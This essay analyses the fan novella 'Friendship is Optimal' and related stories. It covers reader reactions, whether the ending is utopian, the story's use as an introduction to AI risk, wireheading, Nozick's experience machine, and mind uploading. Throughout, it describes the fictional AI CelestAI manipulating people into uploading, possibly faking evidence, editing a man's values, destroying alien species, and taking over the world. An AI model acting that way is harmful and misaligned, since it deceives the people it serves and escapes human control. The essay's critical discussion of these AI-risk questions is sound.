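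Chatoyance and Skyros lean further towards accepting CelestAI. Chatoyance keeps reminding the reader how much power CelestAI has over Lavender, but she also makes Lavender's happiness convincing. Skyros described CelestAI in the comments as "very-nearly-but-not-quite omnibenevolent" and a lot of fun to write, which is a much warmer view than Iceman's story about a dangerous mistake suggests.

All three stories also make CelestAI's job easier by using main characters who have little on Earth to give up. Síofra hates her work, Ryan is grieving, and Greg is a war veteran living in a ruined country that his parents have left. A nurse with a happy marriage, small children and patients who depend on her would be much harder to persuade, at least until her patients and neighbours began to leave. Lars is still the closest to that among the main characters of these stories and the novella. He liked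 his life on Earth and would not leave until CelestAI ruined it.

Nobody in these stories can check what CelestAI tells them, either. She lets Greg listen to his parents talking about him in Equestria, and he decides she faked the conversation because it would be too great a coincidence for them to be discussing him just then. He may be wrong, but she could imitate them perfectly, so nothing he heard could have settled it. Lavender can't confirm that she spoke in a firm voice. Mistral knows that Luna can see everything he is about to say, but he still wants to explain himself to her. Greg is the only one of the three who minds, and the only one still outside Equestria when the question comes up.

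Skyros noticed that many Optimalverse stories end with a long, alienating view of the far future, as Iceman's does, and considered doing the same, but had nothing new to add and thought it would be less satisfying. The last chapter instead stays on the dock, where Mistral walks into a cold wind towards his wife. Neither he nor the reader sees what CelestAI may be doing to other planets by then.

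## How do readers split over the ending?

Iceman's readers see both the contented ponies and what happens to the other planets, and they disagree about whether the ending is happy. Gwern Branwen writes in *MLP* that the novella divided readers about evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. Branwen doesn't cite a survey, and nobody seems to have polled readers, so this is one well-read person's impression. The reaction Branwen quotes as typical doesn't fit either group very well: "I think MLP:FiO would be hell, but it's better than our world today."

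### What readers have said

The largest set of numbers comes from the book-review site Goodreads, where 394 of the 485 people who rated the novella (81%) gave it four or five stars and only 22 gave it one or two. But people can love a story and hate the future it describes. The reviewer Dove Daniel finds the story horrifying and often rereads it. Another reviewer, Stonkus McDonkus, thinks it has almost no redeeming value, but mostly objects to the prose and to human characters who seem to exist only to lose arguments with a machine.

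The written reviews are more informative, and many reviewers don't pick a side. Facedeer sees a little of both the horrifying end of humanity and the slightly odd utopia, and Aaron Gertler quotes this and agrees. A reviewer in 2016 wrote that the story might depict both the greatest genocide imaginable and the creation of countless utopias. Another, writing in Russian, was happy to call it a utopia or a thriller, but knew many people who would be so repelled by the ending that they could only call it horror. So the even split Branwen noticed may exist partly within individual readers.

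CelestAI's catchphrase makes it harder to tell who approves of her. Dove Daniel's review opens by saying that the story satisfies the reviewer's values through friendship and ponies, then calls it horrifying in the next sentence. Readers made the same joke in the FIMFiction comments on *Caelum Est Conterrens* by Chatoyance, where it usually meant that they had enjoyed a chapter. Others in that thread found Chatoyance's CelestAI terrifying, and one was frightened without knowing why. These readers were reacting to the opening chapters of a different story, and many were fans of its author, so their comments are weak evidence of how readers judge Iceman's ending.

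TV Tropes lists the novella under "Misaimed Fandom", its heading for fans who admire what the author meant as a warning. According to the entry, some people had to be told that the story is meant as cosmic horror, a genre about how little humans matter to the powers around them, and not as wish fulfilment. The entry doesn't give a number, but it does show that some readers sincerely admired Equestria early enough for other fans to complain about them.

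Another entry on the page says that the story practically runs on "fridge horror", which strikes people only when they think about a story afterwards. This may explain part of the split. Iceman devotes many pages to Light Sparks's pleasant life and very few to the destroyed planets, so a reader who doesn't think about those planets will finish with a pleasant impression. One Goodreads reviewer wrote in 2024 that this utopia wasn't too awful, and was also glad that the aliens would be safe. Only the six-limbed species is safe, and CelestAI kills the others.

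### From catastrophe to utopia

Sundararaman R., a reviewer on Goodreads, can't see Equestria as utopian in any sense. The reviewer compares it to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society whose members take a drug to stay content, and calls Iceman's story creepier than *Cupcakes*, a notorious pony horror story. This objection is to life inside Equestria, so it would still apply if CelestAI had spared every alien and never manipulated anyone.

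A LessWrong user also thinks the story ends badly, but for a different reason. The user argued that nobody has a complete and consistent set of wants. Lars, for example, wants to be happy and also wants to remain a man who despises ponies. CelestAI can't satisfy both wishes in Equestria, so she has to choose, and nothing in Lars's mind settles which choice is right. With that much freedom, the user argued, she could have done far worse things to people in the name of their own values, and the characters were lucky that she didn't. The user was replying to people who had asked why such a happy story counted as a dystopia. They seemed to think that once engineers have built an AI that reliably finds out what people want and satisfies it without destroying the world, everything else can be left to the AI.

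The Goodreads reviewer inkoguto accepts that Equestria is a utopia compared with our world, but thinks fans are wrong to conclude that everyone should go there, because that would permanently close off every other future. So some people who call the ending a catastrophe would agree that the ponies are happy.

The Eldraeverse blogger thinks humanity failed but was very lucky, since most people who try to build a godlike AI do worse. On LessWrong, jbash told Iceman that CelestAI would be a relatively good outcome for real AI, and that the most likely outcome isn't obviously as good. Another LessWrong user thinks people should probably aim for something like Equestria, since somebody will almost certainly build advanced AI and that could end far worse.

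A commenter who disagreed with the LessWrong critic would choose Iceman's world over the present one, even if it isn't the best possible one, because it keeps much of what people value and most of its inhabitants seem satisfied. Elf M., on Goodreads, writes that humanity ends up in "pretty much the nicest nursing home in the universe". Many people would choose a very good nursing home over a hard life outside, but few would call it the best future for a healthy thirty-year-old.

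The clearest defence of the ending is a Goodreads review from February 2015. The reviewer insists that the story is "a utopia not a dystopia!" because humanity's fate could be only slightly better and is far better than almost anything remotely plausible. But the reviewer also says the events are definitely a dystopia for every other species except one.

This reviewer and the Eldraeverse blogger agree on nearly everything except how much better things could have been. Both think that humanity did very well compared with what was likely, and that CelestAI does some terrible things. Yet one calls the result a utopia, and the other uses it as an example of what goes wrong when people build a god by accident. The LessWrong critic and the commenter had a similar argument, and the commenter suggested that they might just be using "utopia" and "dystopia" differently and should drop both words. The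 critic agreed and regretted how much time people waste arguing over what a word covers.

### The same ending, compared with different things

Readers can agree about the story and still judge its ending very differently. Suppose that several readers give possible futures the same scores for how good they are for humanity. In this invented example, extinction gets 0, the world of 2012 continuing unchanged gets 20, Equestria gets 60, and the future that a carefully designed AI would have produced gets 100. The readers also agree that if Hanna had done nothing, some other AI would have taken over, with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the best future, for an average score of 10.

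| What the reader compares Equestria with | Score | Equestria (60) is |
|---|---|---|
| The future from a carefully designed AI | 100 | 40 points worse |
| The world of 2012, unchanged | 20 | 40 points better |
| What would have happened without CelestAI | 10 | 50 points better |
| Extinction | 0 | 60 points better |

A reader who makes the first comparison sees a huge, permanent loss and may well call it a catastrophe. A reader who makes the second concludes that Equestria is better than the present world, and one who makes either of the last two concludes that humanity had a lucky escape. Describing Equestria in more detail won't settle the disagreement, because these readers already agree about what it is like.

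Whether someone calls Equestria a utopia also depends on their threshold for the word. They will if they use it for any future above 50, but not if they reserve it for futures above 95.

Comparing the ending with the present is complicated because the present world won't stay as it is. As with Hanna's decision to go ahead, a lot depends on how likely a much worse AI is to arrive first. Many people on LessWrong expect AI to kill everyone, which probably explains some of the warmth towards CelestAI there. They may find its pony world no more appealing than other readers do, but have lower hopes for the world it replaces.

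The result also depends on which species the reader counts. Suppose CelestAI meets ten other intelligent species, each of which would have stayed at 20 if left alone. She uploads one, which rises to 60, and destroys the other nine. Compared with leaving everyone as they were, humans gain 40 points, the uploaded species gains 40, and the other nine lose 180 between them. The ending is 40 points better if the reader counts only humans, but 100 points worse if the reader counts every species.

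Generated ponies could make the total positive again. If there are ten times as many of them as uploaded humans, and their lives are just as good, they add 600 points. But philosophers disagree about whether creating a happy person counts as a benefit, since nobody would have missed out if CelestAI hadn't created them. A reader who thinks it does can excuse almost any harm CelestAI causes, as long as she creates enough happy ponies.

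### What they would still disagree about

Even if readers agreed on one comparison and on who counts, they would still disagree about whether Equestria deserves its 60. Sundararaman R. would presumably give it much less, since that review treats the ponies' contentment as something like the effect of a drug. A reader who thinks uploading kills a person and creates a copy would have to score Equestria as the extinction of humanity, followed by a new population of ponies.

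They would also disagree about whether CelestAI's methods make the ending worse. The LessWrong critic expected that people who accept an upload as themselves would tend to like the ending while disliking how CelestAI gets there. That position is reasonable, since many people are glad to live in countries their ancestors took by force and still think the conquest was wrong. But a country can later admit what it did and try to compensate people. That can't happen in Equestria, because the ponies very probably never find out.

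It is harder to judge whether people would control their own lives under CelestAI. A member of The Motte, a discussion forum that used to be on Reddit, remembered the novella when asking whether there could be an ideal state for humans. The poster would prefer the life of Lazarus Long, Robert Heinlein's hero who lives for many centuries, because it offers adventure, self-determination and a big loving family. CelestAI could easily provide the adventure and the family, though they would all be ponies. She could also provide a life that felt self-determined, in which the poster made hard choices and lived with the results. But she would have arranged those choices, and she could change them whenever she calculated that this would satisfy the poster more.

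Readers who find that intolerable and readers who don't mind it may not be able to persuade each other. Those who don't mind can say that nobody on Earth chooses their circumstances either. Those who object can answer that on Earth nobody else chooses those circumstances with a plan for how the person will respond. Inkoguto's complaint about closing off other futures applies the same worry to the whole species. Even if Equestria is better than anything humans would have built, they can no longer change their minds and build something else.

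### What did Iceman intend?

Iceman meant the story as a warning. Sundararaman R. quotes Iceman as saying it is about the consequences of getting an AI's goals "mostly right", which fits with Iceman's wish to draw attention to AI safety. The TV Tropes entry also says it is supposed to be horror.

That still leaves open how bad the ending is. A warning about getting the goals completely wrong could end with everyone dead, as the smile AI's plague would have done. In a story about getting them mostly right, most things have to turn out well for the humans. Iceman can also warn about a future that is better than the present, if building it means losing one that is better still. So a reader who takes the warning seriously could hold any of the views above, including the reviewer's view that the ending is a utopia.

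Years later, Iceman posted a mock-solemn comment on LessWrong which said that Clippy, the imaginary paperclip AI, was only an amusing fiction and that CelestAI was more likely to exist, partly because more people would try to build her and partly because the internet has more discussion of ponies than of paperclips. This comment led jbash to say that CelestAI would be a relatively good outcome. Another user, green_leaf, jokingly congratulated Iceman on saving humankind and promised to send some bits, the game's currency, once everyone had uploaded. The joke depends on CelestAI seeming good compared with Clippy, even though Iceman wrote the story as horror.

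Iceman could have made the warning more obvious. Inkoguto, on Goodreads, remembers Yudkowsky saying somewhere that he would have made Equestria more clearly flawed, for instance by giving the ponies limited lifespans. Inkoguto thinks this might have made the story a more effective cautionary tale, but that it would have lost its deeper layers. That seems right, because if the ponies died at eighty, nearly all readers would agree that Hanna had made a terrible mistake, and they would not have to work out what they objected to in a long, happy life under CelestAI's care.

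### Does the horror story make people want to go?

According to an essay from the rationalist community, Iceman's novella is nominally a horror story, but its main effect on readers is to make them want to live in its pony heaven. The essay also blames the novella and other writing from LessWrong for an all-or-nothing attitude to AI, in which the only stable futures are heaven and hell.

Some readers do react as the essay describes. Rebecca, who read the novella in 2023 without having watched the series, found it disturbing and thought it showed that even a benevolent AI could create a dystopia. She also found a world made to fulfil all her desires "sorely tempting". The 2024 reviewer who was glad about the aliens had begun to wonder in the middle of the day what being a pony was like, and really wanted to try the game. Both still seem to have noticed that something was wrong. Sundararaman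 R. and Dove Daniel, however, were more horrified than tempted, so the essay is probably wrong that temptation is the main effect on readers. It may be the main effect on people who already wanted to live forever.

The charge about heaven and hell fits the plot better than the ending. One AI quickly gains control of everything and permanently settles the future, which leaves no room for a middling outcome that people could slowly improve. But CelestAI's victory leads to neither a plain heaven nor a plain hell, so a reader who believed those were the only two possibilities would have trouble saying which one Iceman had described.

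A reader who wants to live in Equestria might want someone to build CelestAI as soon as possible, which would be the worst result from Iceman's point of view. But the warning could still work if the reader sees how much there is to gain from powerful AI and concludes that it is worth taking the time to build one without the ponies.

### Is it a good introduction to AI risk?

The reviewer who called the ending a utopia also called the novella the best introduction to many ideas about friendly AI. It has no technical details, because nobody has worked them out, but the reviewer thought it gave people the right feeling. Christian Kleineidam, another reviewer on Goodreads, contrasted it with *Terminator*, whose killer robots he thought gave a misleading picture of the future. CelestAI has no hatred or anger, so a newcomer who expects a dangerous AI to be hostile can learn from her that an AI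 could be friendly, follow its rules and still take over the world.

When a LessWrong user was choosing readings to introduce people to AI risk, another user suggested *Friendship is Optimal* because its AI is "almost right" to about the right degree. The first user wanted a future that would seem inspiring and fun, and suspected that people who weren't fans of the series would miss most of Equestria's appeal.

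The other user didn't think this was much of a problem. Equestria's appeal is close to that of *The Sims* or *World of Warcraft*, and millions of people understand that appeal without caring about ponies. The ponies also help the story because they are strange enough to make the paradise seem like someone else's wish. If Iceman had written about a beach where everyone is young and rich, many readers would have wanted to go there too much to notice that an AI had chosen it for them. With ponies, they can see both that the inhabitants are happy and that nobody asked the rest of humanity whether they wanted to become ponies.

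A Goodreads reviewer in 2019 described almost exactly this effect. The silliness of the ponies gave the reviewer a visceral sense that the ending was good by utilitarian standards, which count only how well off everyone is, but instinctively bad. The reviewer imagined that a Catholic might feel the same about the sort of future that transhumanists usually consider good. Transhumanists can learn something useful from this, since people who want to upload everyone seldom see that future as an outsider would.

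The effect should be weaker for pony fans. Someone who already daydreams about Equestria sees the arbitrary part of CelestAI's goal as a bonus, so only the story's other horrors can disturb them. If so, fans on FIMFiction should have been more likely than other readers to need to be told that the story was horror. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Rebecca's temptation shows that a reader doesn't have to like ponies to want what CelestAI offers.

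The user who recommended the story didn't think all of it would suit the reading list, but thought Chapter 6 alone might be useful as a contrast to another LessWrong story about a good future. The same user also complained more generally about how people introduce AI risk, and this complaint counts against most of Iceman's plot. To accept the usual argument, a newcomer has to believe that someone will build an AI with general abilities, that it will improve itself explosively, and that it will be destructive. If a newcomer gives these claims probabilities of, say, 80%, 30% and 50%, each assuming the ones before it, the whole argument has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 12%. If an AI could be just as destructive without the explosive growth, the middle step isn't needed and the figure is 40%. The user advised explaining the simpler danger first and adding the explosion later, to show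 that things could be even worse.

*Friendship is Optimal* does the reverse. It relies on the explosive growth, and also on uploading and a way to turn planets into computers. Stonkus McDonkus refused to take the story seriously for this reason. The review lists the story's assumptions, including that an AI could improve itself beyond what its designers imagined and that uploading is possible at all, and calls them unproven and implausible. A reader who is sure that uploading is impossible can easily dismiss the whole story, although an AI with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous without uploading.

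Some readers also object to the human characters. According to inkoguto, Yudkowsky said they were so incompetent that they "should be taken out and shot". Stonkus McDonkus thought such foolish people made the AI's victories unimpressive. A newcomer could reasonably conclude that sensible people would have stopped CelestAI, whereas LessWrong's argument was that sensible people would lose too. CelestAI also opens a chain of shops, while Sundararaman R. expected a real runaway AI to act so subtly that people would hardly notice until it was too late.

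The story may have led many people to worry about AI doom anyway. *noosphere89's shortform*, on LessWrong, repeats a claim from a chat server that many of the people worried about AI doom came to the subject through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and *Friendship is Optimal*. No figures support this, and the Harry Potter novel had far more readers, so it is hard to know how many came through *Friendship is Optimal*. In noosphere89's view, the claim is a criticism, because much writing about AI doom resembles good fan fiction, and fiction is a poor reason to believe that AI will kill everyone.

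The criticism is fair when applied to people who believe in the danger because they found CelestAI convincing. But many people first take an interest in a subject because of a story and look for better reasons later. The novella is a good introduction to the question of what goals a powerful AI should have. Readers' disagreement over the ending helps, because a newcomer who argues about it with a friend will soon have to say what a better goal would have been.

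## Is life in the simulated Equestria wireheading?

Sundararaman R. suggested on Goodreads that the ponies' contentment is like the effect of a drug. Whether it is depends on what they do all day, and Light Sparks and Hoppy Times spend their days very differently.

### Life inside a shard

Light Sparks lives rather like a student who never has to graduate. He studies magic, works on puzzles, spends time with Butterscotch, and goes to Dark Roast's coffee shop. He has a chest that holds far more than its size should allow, and according to TV Tropes, he remarks that a pony who knew enough magic could expand it to hold a roomful. His world has rules, and learning them lets him do more in it.

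CelestAI rewards Light Sparks with bits and badges. She uses bits partly to steer ponies, so a large payment may mean that she wants him to do more of something, not that he enjoyed it. He treats bits as a measure of satisfaction when he compares what he earned for an idea with what he earned for sex. If he began to study mainly to collect bits, he would be wireheading himself in a small way, by chasing the number instead of the satisfaction it was supposed to measure.

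In the novella's fifth chapter, CelestAI shows Lars roughly the life of drink and sex that he later leads as the pony Hoppy Times, long before he agrees to it. Lars dares her to try to persuade him to upload, and she shows him about twenty ponies drinking from red plastic cups around a huge barrel. One is a pegasus the colour of red ale with a beer mug on his flank, and Lars somehow understands that this is meant to be him. He would enjoy the party, but not as a pony and not for $15,000, the price at the time. He decides that CelestAI will never win over normal people.

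### Does the definition fit?

In the same chapter, CelestAI tells Lars that people want calm, safety, joy, beauty, compassion, harmony and too many other things to list, and that most of these can't be reduced to joy. A wireheading AI wouldn't need to consider all these wants, because it could just stimulate everyone's pleasure centres.

A little later, though, she compares her work to making sweets. Calories were scarce when humans evolved, so people came to like sugar and fat, and then used their intelligence to make chocolate bars that taste better than anything in nature. She says she will do the same for all of life, and turn Equestria into one big sugar bowl that never makes anyone fat. This sounds much closer to wireheading, because sweetness used to be a sign of useful calories and she is offering it for its own sake.

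The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because wireheading is a serious charge only when a pleasure is separated from what the person cares about. It doesn't matter much if the pleasure is separated from the purpose it evolved to serve. Hardly anyone eats cake for the calories, so people lose nothing if a cake doesn't make them fat. Friendship presumably evolved because allies helped people survive, but people mostly want the friends themselves. Someone in no danger can therefore enjoy a friendship without losing anything, while someone who gets the warm feeling without a friend is missing what they mainly wanted.

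Light Sparks's lessons mostly pass this test. He wants to master magic, he starts with no skill, and his pleasure comes from getting better. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* describes the opposite case. The futurist Gregory Stock had predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and that real research would not be fun enough to compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them, because he wanted to make discoveries as well as feel the joy. CelestAI could easily give Light Sparks the equivalent of the pill, but she doesn't because he, like Yudkowsky, wants the achievement as well as the pleasure.

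But it is less clear that his successes are his own. CelestAI gives Light Sparks puzzles he can just about solve, as a good teacher would, but a teacher's student can still fail the exam. She predicts him so well that he should fail only when failing will satisfy him more in the long run. If he became lazier, she would presumably make the puzzles easier, and he would succeed about as often. He does learn magic, but his successes reflect her planning as much as his talent. Yudkowsky counted this as a loss too. In the same essay he wrote that he cares whether people reached a state through their own efforts, and that a puppet master outside can change how much he values an otherwise identical outcome. But most people who play video games enjoy winning, even though they know the designers wanted them to win.

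Lars, who becomes Hoppy Times, is a worse case than Light Sparks. CelestAI can make a person's life match their wants by changing either one. She mostly changes Light Sparks's life, whereas she changed Lars's wants, at his request. The drinking isn't the problem, since he enjoyed that on Earth too. Changing his wants isn't wireheading in the strict sense, because she doesn't produce his pleasure directly and he has to go to the party to enjoy it. But it has the same fault, because his satisfaction no longer depends on what he cared about when he walked into the centre.

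CelestAI would presumably also provide strict wireheading to anyone who wanted only bliss, as long as it involved ponies. So the amount of wireheading in Equestria depends on how many people want it or can be led to want it.

### Nozick's experience machine

Philosophers usually discuss this question through a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick imagines that scientists can stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience that person wants, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Meanwhile, the person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. They choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. Inside, they think it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after others.

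Nozick expected readers to refuse, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. He suggested three other things they might care about. They want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thought someone who had floated in the tank for years would be "an indeterminate blob", not brave, kind or witty. Finally, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans could construct.

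Equestria does well on the first two. Light Sparks solves his own puzzles and has a character that other ponies know and respond to. He also knows where he is, unlike the people in the tank, who have forgotten. Equestria does badly on the third because CelestAI created nearly everything he will discover. He might be content with that, but a physicist who wanted to know how the universe works or a monk who wanted to know God would get a world made by CelestAI instead.

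Nozick then imagined more machines to supply whatever the first one lacked, including a "transformation machine" that would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. He thought it obvious that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine. Lars does the reverse, moving to Equestria first and having CelestAI transform him when he finds that he hates it.

Nozick returned to the subject in *The Examined Life* (1989), where he describes a man who is happy only because everyone deceives him. Critics pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs, and his children detest him. Few parents would want this life for a child, however pleasant it felt. The man wants his family to actually love him, not just to believe that they do.

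Light Sparks is much better off than this man, because Butterscotch really loves him. He is worse off in his knowledge of the outside world, since he very probably never learns what happened to the Earth's forests or to the aliens. How well his life goes depends on which theory of well-being we use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a standard desire theory, on which a person's life goes better when they actually get what they want, and a subjective version, on which they need only believe they have got it. CelestAI seems to use the subjective version for everything outside Equestria. Inside it, she makes Butterscotch conscious, even though a convincing puppet would have fooled Light Sparks just as well. That may have little to do with honesty, because a conscious Butterscotch is also one more mind whose satisfaction CelestAI can add to her total.

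In the same book, Nozick considers a machine that gives everyone the same illusion, with each person experiencing their own part of it. He objects to this less than to being alone in an illusion, but he still objects, because he wants the world to be real as well as shared. Equestria is less shared than that illusion, since most people live in separate shards, but it is less of an illusion. When Light Sparks has coffee with Dark Roast, the coffee is simulated, but he is really talking to his old friend, unless uploading only makes copies.

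Nozick also pointed out that most people would prefer a life of rising happiness to one of falling happiness, even if the rising life had the same total happiness or slightly less. If so, an AI that satisfies values has a good reason to start people low. This may be another reason Light Sparks begins without magic.

Nozick set aside people who would plug into the experience machine to escape something terrible, such as a life of torture, because their choice doesn't show that the machine offers the best life. For the same reason, the choices of Rachel and the dying patients don't show that Equestria offers the best life. David's choice is a better test because he is only lonely.

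### Do people refuse because they want reality?

Nozick's argument depends on most people refusing the machine, and on their refusing because they value reality. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 story to first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested a shorter version in *Nozick's experience machine*, and 71% of participants preferred reality.

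Students in Weijers's study who refused to enter Nozick's experience machine often gave reasons that don't support his argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of them rejected some part of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9% said, roughly, that coming out every two years would be depressing.

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, de Brigard (2010) reversed the choice to test whether people were just attached to the life they already had. He told students that they had been living in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results for three versions of the question.

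| What students learned about their real life | Wanted to return to it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Nearly all of the people should have left, even for prison, if they valued reality above everything, and nearly all should have left for Monaco if they cared only about pleasure. De Brigard attributes their choices to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people may also dislike the risk, and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users already find meaning in simulated experiences.

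The samples were small, and the prison figure is 3 students out of 24. The philosopher Basil Smith also objected that a person who leaves the machine loses everyone they know, and that wanting to keep one's friends isn't a bias. When Smith's version stressed that people would have to start again in the real world, 71% preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in a similar test by De Brigard. But attachment to friends seems unlikely to save Nozick's argument, because the friends in these stories are simulated too.

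Weijers tried to remove the distortions one at a time. Cutting distracting details from Nozick's story lowered the preference for reality by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger called Boris should do, instead of what the student would do, lowered it by another 12. In the last version, Boris learns that he has already spent half his life in a machine without noticing, so neither choice is the status quo. About 44% of the students preferred reality in this version, 40 points lower than with Nozick's story, and slightly more than half thought Boris should connect. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

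An earlier round of the experiment, in 2011, described a machine more like Equestria, in which people still made their own decisions, worked towards goals and sometimes felt grief. Of the students asked, 75 of 124 (60%) thought Boris should connect if he had already spent half his life inside, and 45 of 93 (48%) thought he should if he hadn't. In the 2012 round the decisions only felt real, and support was about four points lower in each case. Differences that small could easily be chance, so the students don't seem to have cared very much whether the decisions were real, whereas Yudkowsky and Nozick both cared a lot.

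CelestAI's methods make more sense if De Brigard is right. She gives David a girlfriend and a daily routine inside the game before she offers to upload him, so part of the life he is attached to is already in Equestria. For people who emigrate late, most of that life is already there. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists people's reluctance to give up responsibility for their loved ones as another possible distortion, and CelestAI can remove this obstacle by uploading the loved ones first. Status quo bias is also a reason to distrust any poll taken inside Equestria. Nearly all the ponies would say they wanted to stay, but many people would say the same about almost any tolerable life they were used to.

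Philosophers are more opposed to the machine than Weijers's students were to Boris's. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers whether they would enter the experience machine. About 13% said yes and 77% said no. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2018 study by Guido Löhr found little sign that philosophers are better than other people at sticking to the terms of the thought experiment. Among participants who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had misread or resisted part of the story.

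The survey also asked what happens to someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation. About 54% of the philosophers called it death, and 27% called it survival. So a philosopher could turn CelestAI down because they think uploading would kill them, without having any opinion about wireheading.

### Friends made to order

None of the machines in these experiments was described as containing other conscious minds. Equestria has them because CelestAI creates conscious ponies, so much of the complaint that her world is lonely and fake doesn't apply. But these ponies are people too, with the same moral worth as the people she creates them for.

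One reason she needs them is that uploaded people don't match up neatly. In the fifth chapter, she tells Lars that about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so some men would be left without a partner even if everyone else paired off. She adds that men and women often want things the other doesn't offer. With only uploaded people, she would have to compromise, but she can satisfy everyone by making partners to order.

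The rationalist essay that criticized readers for wanting to live in pony heaven suggests a less obvious reason why CelestAI gives each person a circle of friends. She is cleverer and more patient than any friend, and could be all the company anyone needs, but most people would come to resent spending all day with someone better than them at everything. According to the essay, people barely tolerate human geniuses and are happiest when the geniuses are somewhere else. Absorbed in their circle of friends, they forget that everyone they meet is CelestAI in disguise.

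The point about resentment is convincing, and it explains why CelestAI doesn't appear as herself at every party. The claim about disguise was true of Butterscotch while David was playing the game, but it is misleading once she has a mind of her own. The essay accepts that generated ponies are full people, and a person isn't a disguise for whoever created her. It would be fairer to say that CelestAI chose Butterscotch's traits with Light Sparks in mind.

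The case for making her is fairly strong. She enjoys her life, she loves Light Sparks, and she wouldn't exist otherwise. CelestAI tries to satisfy her values as well as his. Human parents also have children for their own reasons, such as wanting company or help on the farm, and they shape what their children like, all without the children agreeing beforehand.

But parents can't decide what a child will want at thirty, and many children leave the farm. Butterscotch may be free to leave Light Sparks, but CelestAI made her very unlikely to want to. In one of Douglas Adams's comic novels, a talking animal bred to want to be eaten comes to the table and recommends parts of its body to the diners. The animal is sincere and quite happy, but the human hero is appalled, and its agreement doesn't reassure him because somebody bred it to agree.

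It is hard to say whom CelestAI wrongs by doing this. The Lars who existed before she edited him would have objected, but Butterscotch had no earlier wishes to override. We also can't easily say that Butterscotch is worse off than she would have been, because a more independent pony would have been somebody else. The objection has to be that nobody should make a person for this purpose, even if the person turns out to be happy.

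The problem remains even though CelestAI counts both ponies equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Light Sparks and a Butterscotch designed for him would each score 50 points. A Butterscotch designed with nobody in mind would also score 50, but Light Sparks would score only 45 with her, because they wouldn't suit each other quite as well. CelestAI would choose the first plan, which totals 100 points rather than 95. She would do so every time, because she can't change Light Sparks's existing values without his agreement, but she can still choose Butterscotch's. Light Sparks therefore influences what Butterscotch is like, without her having any influence on what he is like.

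The Eldraeverse blogger's complaint about unchecked values applies most strongly when the uploaded person has ugly wishes. Someone who enjoyed bullying would be hard for the AI to satisfy, since the victim's misery would count against its total of satisfied values. The AI could solve this by creating a pony who didn't mind being bullied. Nobody would suffer, but most people would still think something had gone badly wrong in that shard.

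Made-to-order ponies may also weaken uploaded people's ties to each other. Yudkowsky's 2009 short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* has a similar idea: an AI separates men from women and gives each of them a partner designed for them. The new partners are delightful, but the outcome is still a failed utopia, partly because people have lost the husbands and wives they already had. CelestAI doesn't separate anyone by force, but because she can always make somebody who fits better, uploaded people have less reason to put up with each other. Ryan and Amy drift apart for this reason in *Veritas Vos Liberabit*. David and James stay friends after they emigrate, but the coffee shop is only sometimes connected to Light Sparks's shard, and on other days he has Butterscotch for company.

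## Does the person who uploads survive?

If uploading killed David and James and made copies of them, the two ponies in the coffee shop are remembering a friendship between other people. A reader who believes this has little reason to weigh the rest of the ending, because caring for the copies doesn't undo the killing of nearly every human.

Some commenters on the novella seem to have objected on these grounds. The Eldraeverse blogger dismissed the "wibbling in the comments from people who believe in continuity identity", presumably people who think a person lasts only as long as some process continues unbroken. Yet the blogger calls the ponies minds "recognizably descended from their previous iterations", which does not go as far as saying they are the same people.

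CelestAI's eagerness to upload everyone doesn't show that they survive. To add up a person's satisfaction over a whole life, she needs a rule for which later mind counts as that person. She evidently counts Light Sparks as David, since she can make contented ponies without him and would otherwise have little reason to persuade him to upload. But the rule presumably came from Hanna, as did the definition of a human. If Hanna got it wrong, CelestAI would be killing the people she uploads while counting each upload as a success.

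### What CelestAI does to the brain

In the novella, uploading destroys the body, the memories carry over, and CelestAI ends up knowing everything about the person's mind. Several procedures would fit that description, and *Mind Uploading* (2014), by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes three.

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to each neuron, learns to imitate it and then takes over its job, until a computer may be doing all the brain's work. The person could stay awake throughout. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner records the brain without harming it. Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon, but an AI that can take planets apart should be able to build one. CelestAI may therefore destroy the bodies by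 choice.

In *Caelum Est Conterrens*, the wires that grow through Síofra's brain seem to record her neurons without taking over their function, so the process is a slow kind of destructive uploading.

### The same body or the same mind?

On biological theories of identity, a person survives only if their brain or living body does. David therefore dies at the centre, and Light Sparks is a new person who believes he is David. On psychological theories, a person survives if their later memories and other mental states grow out of the earlier ones in the right way. David then survives, provided Light Sparks is conscious. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% a biological one.

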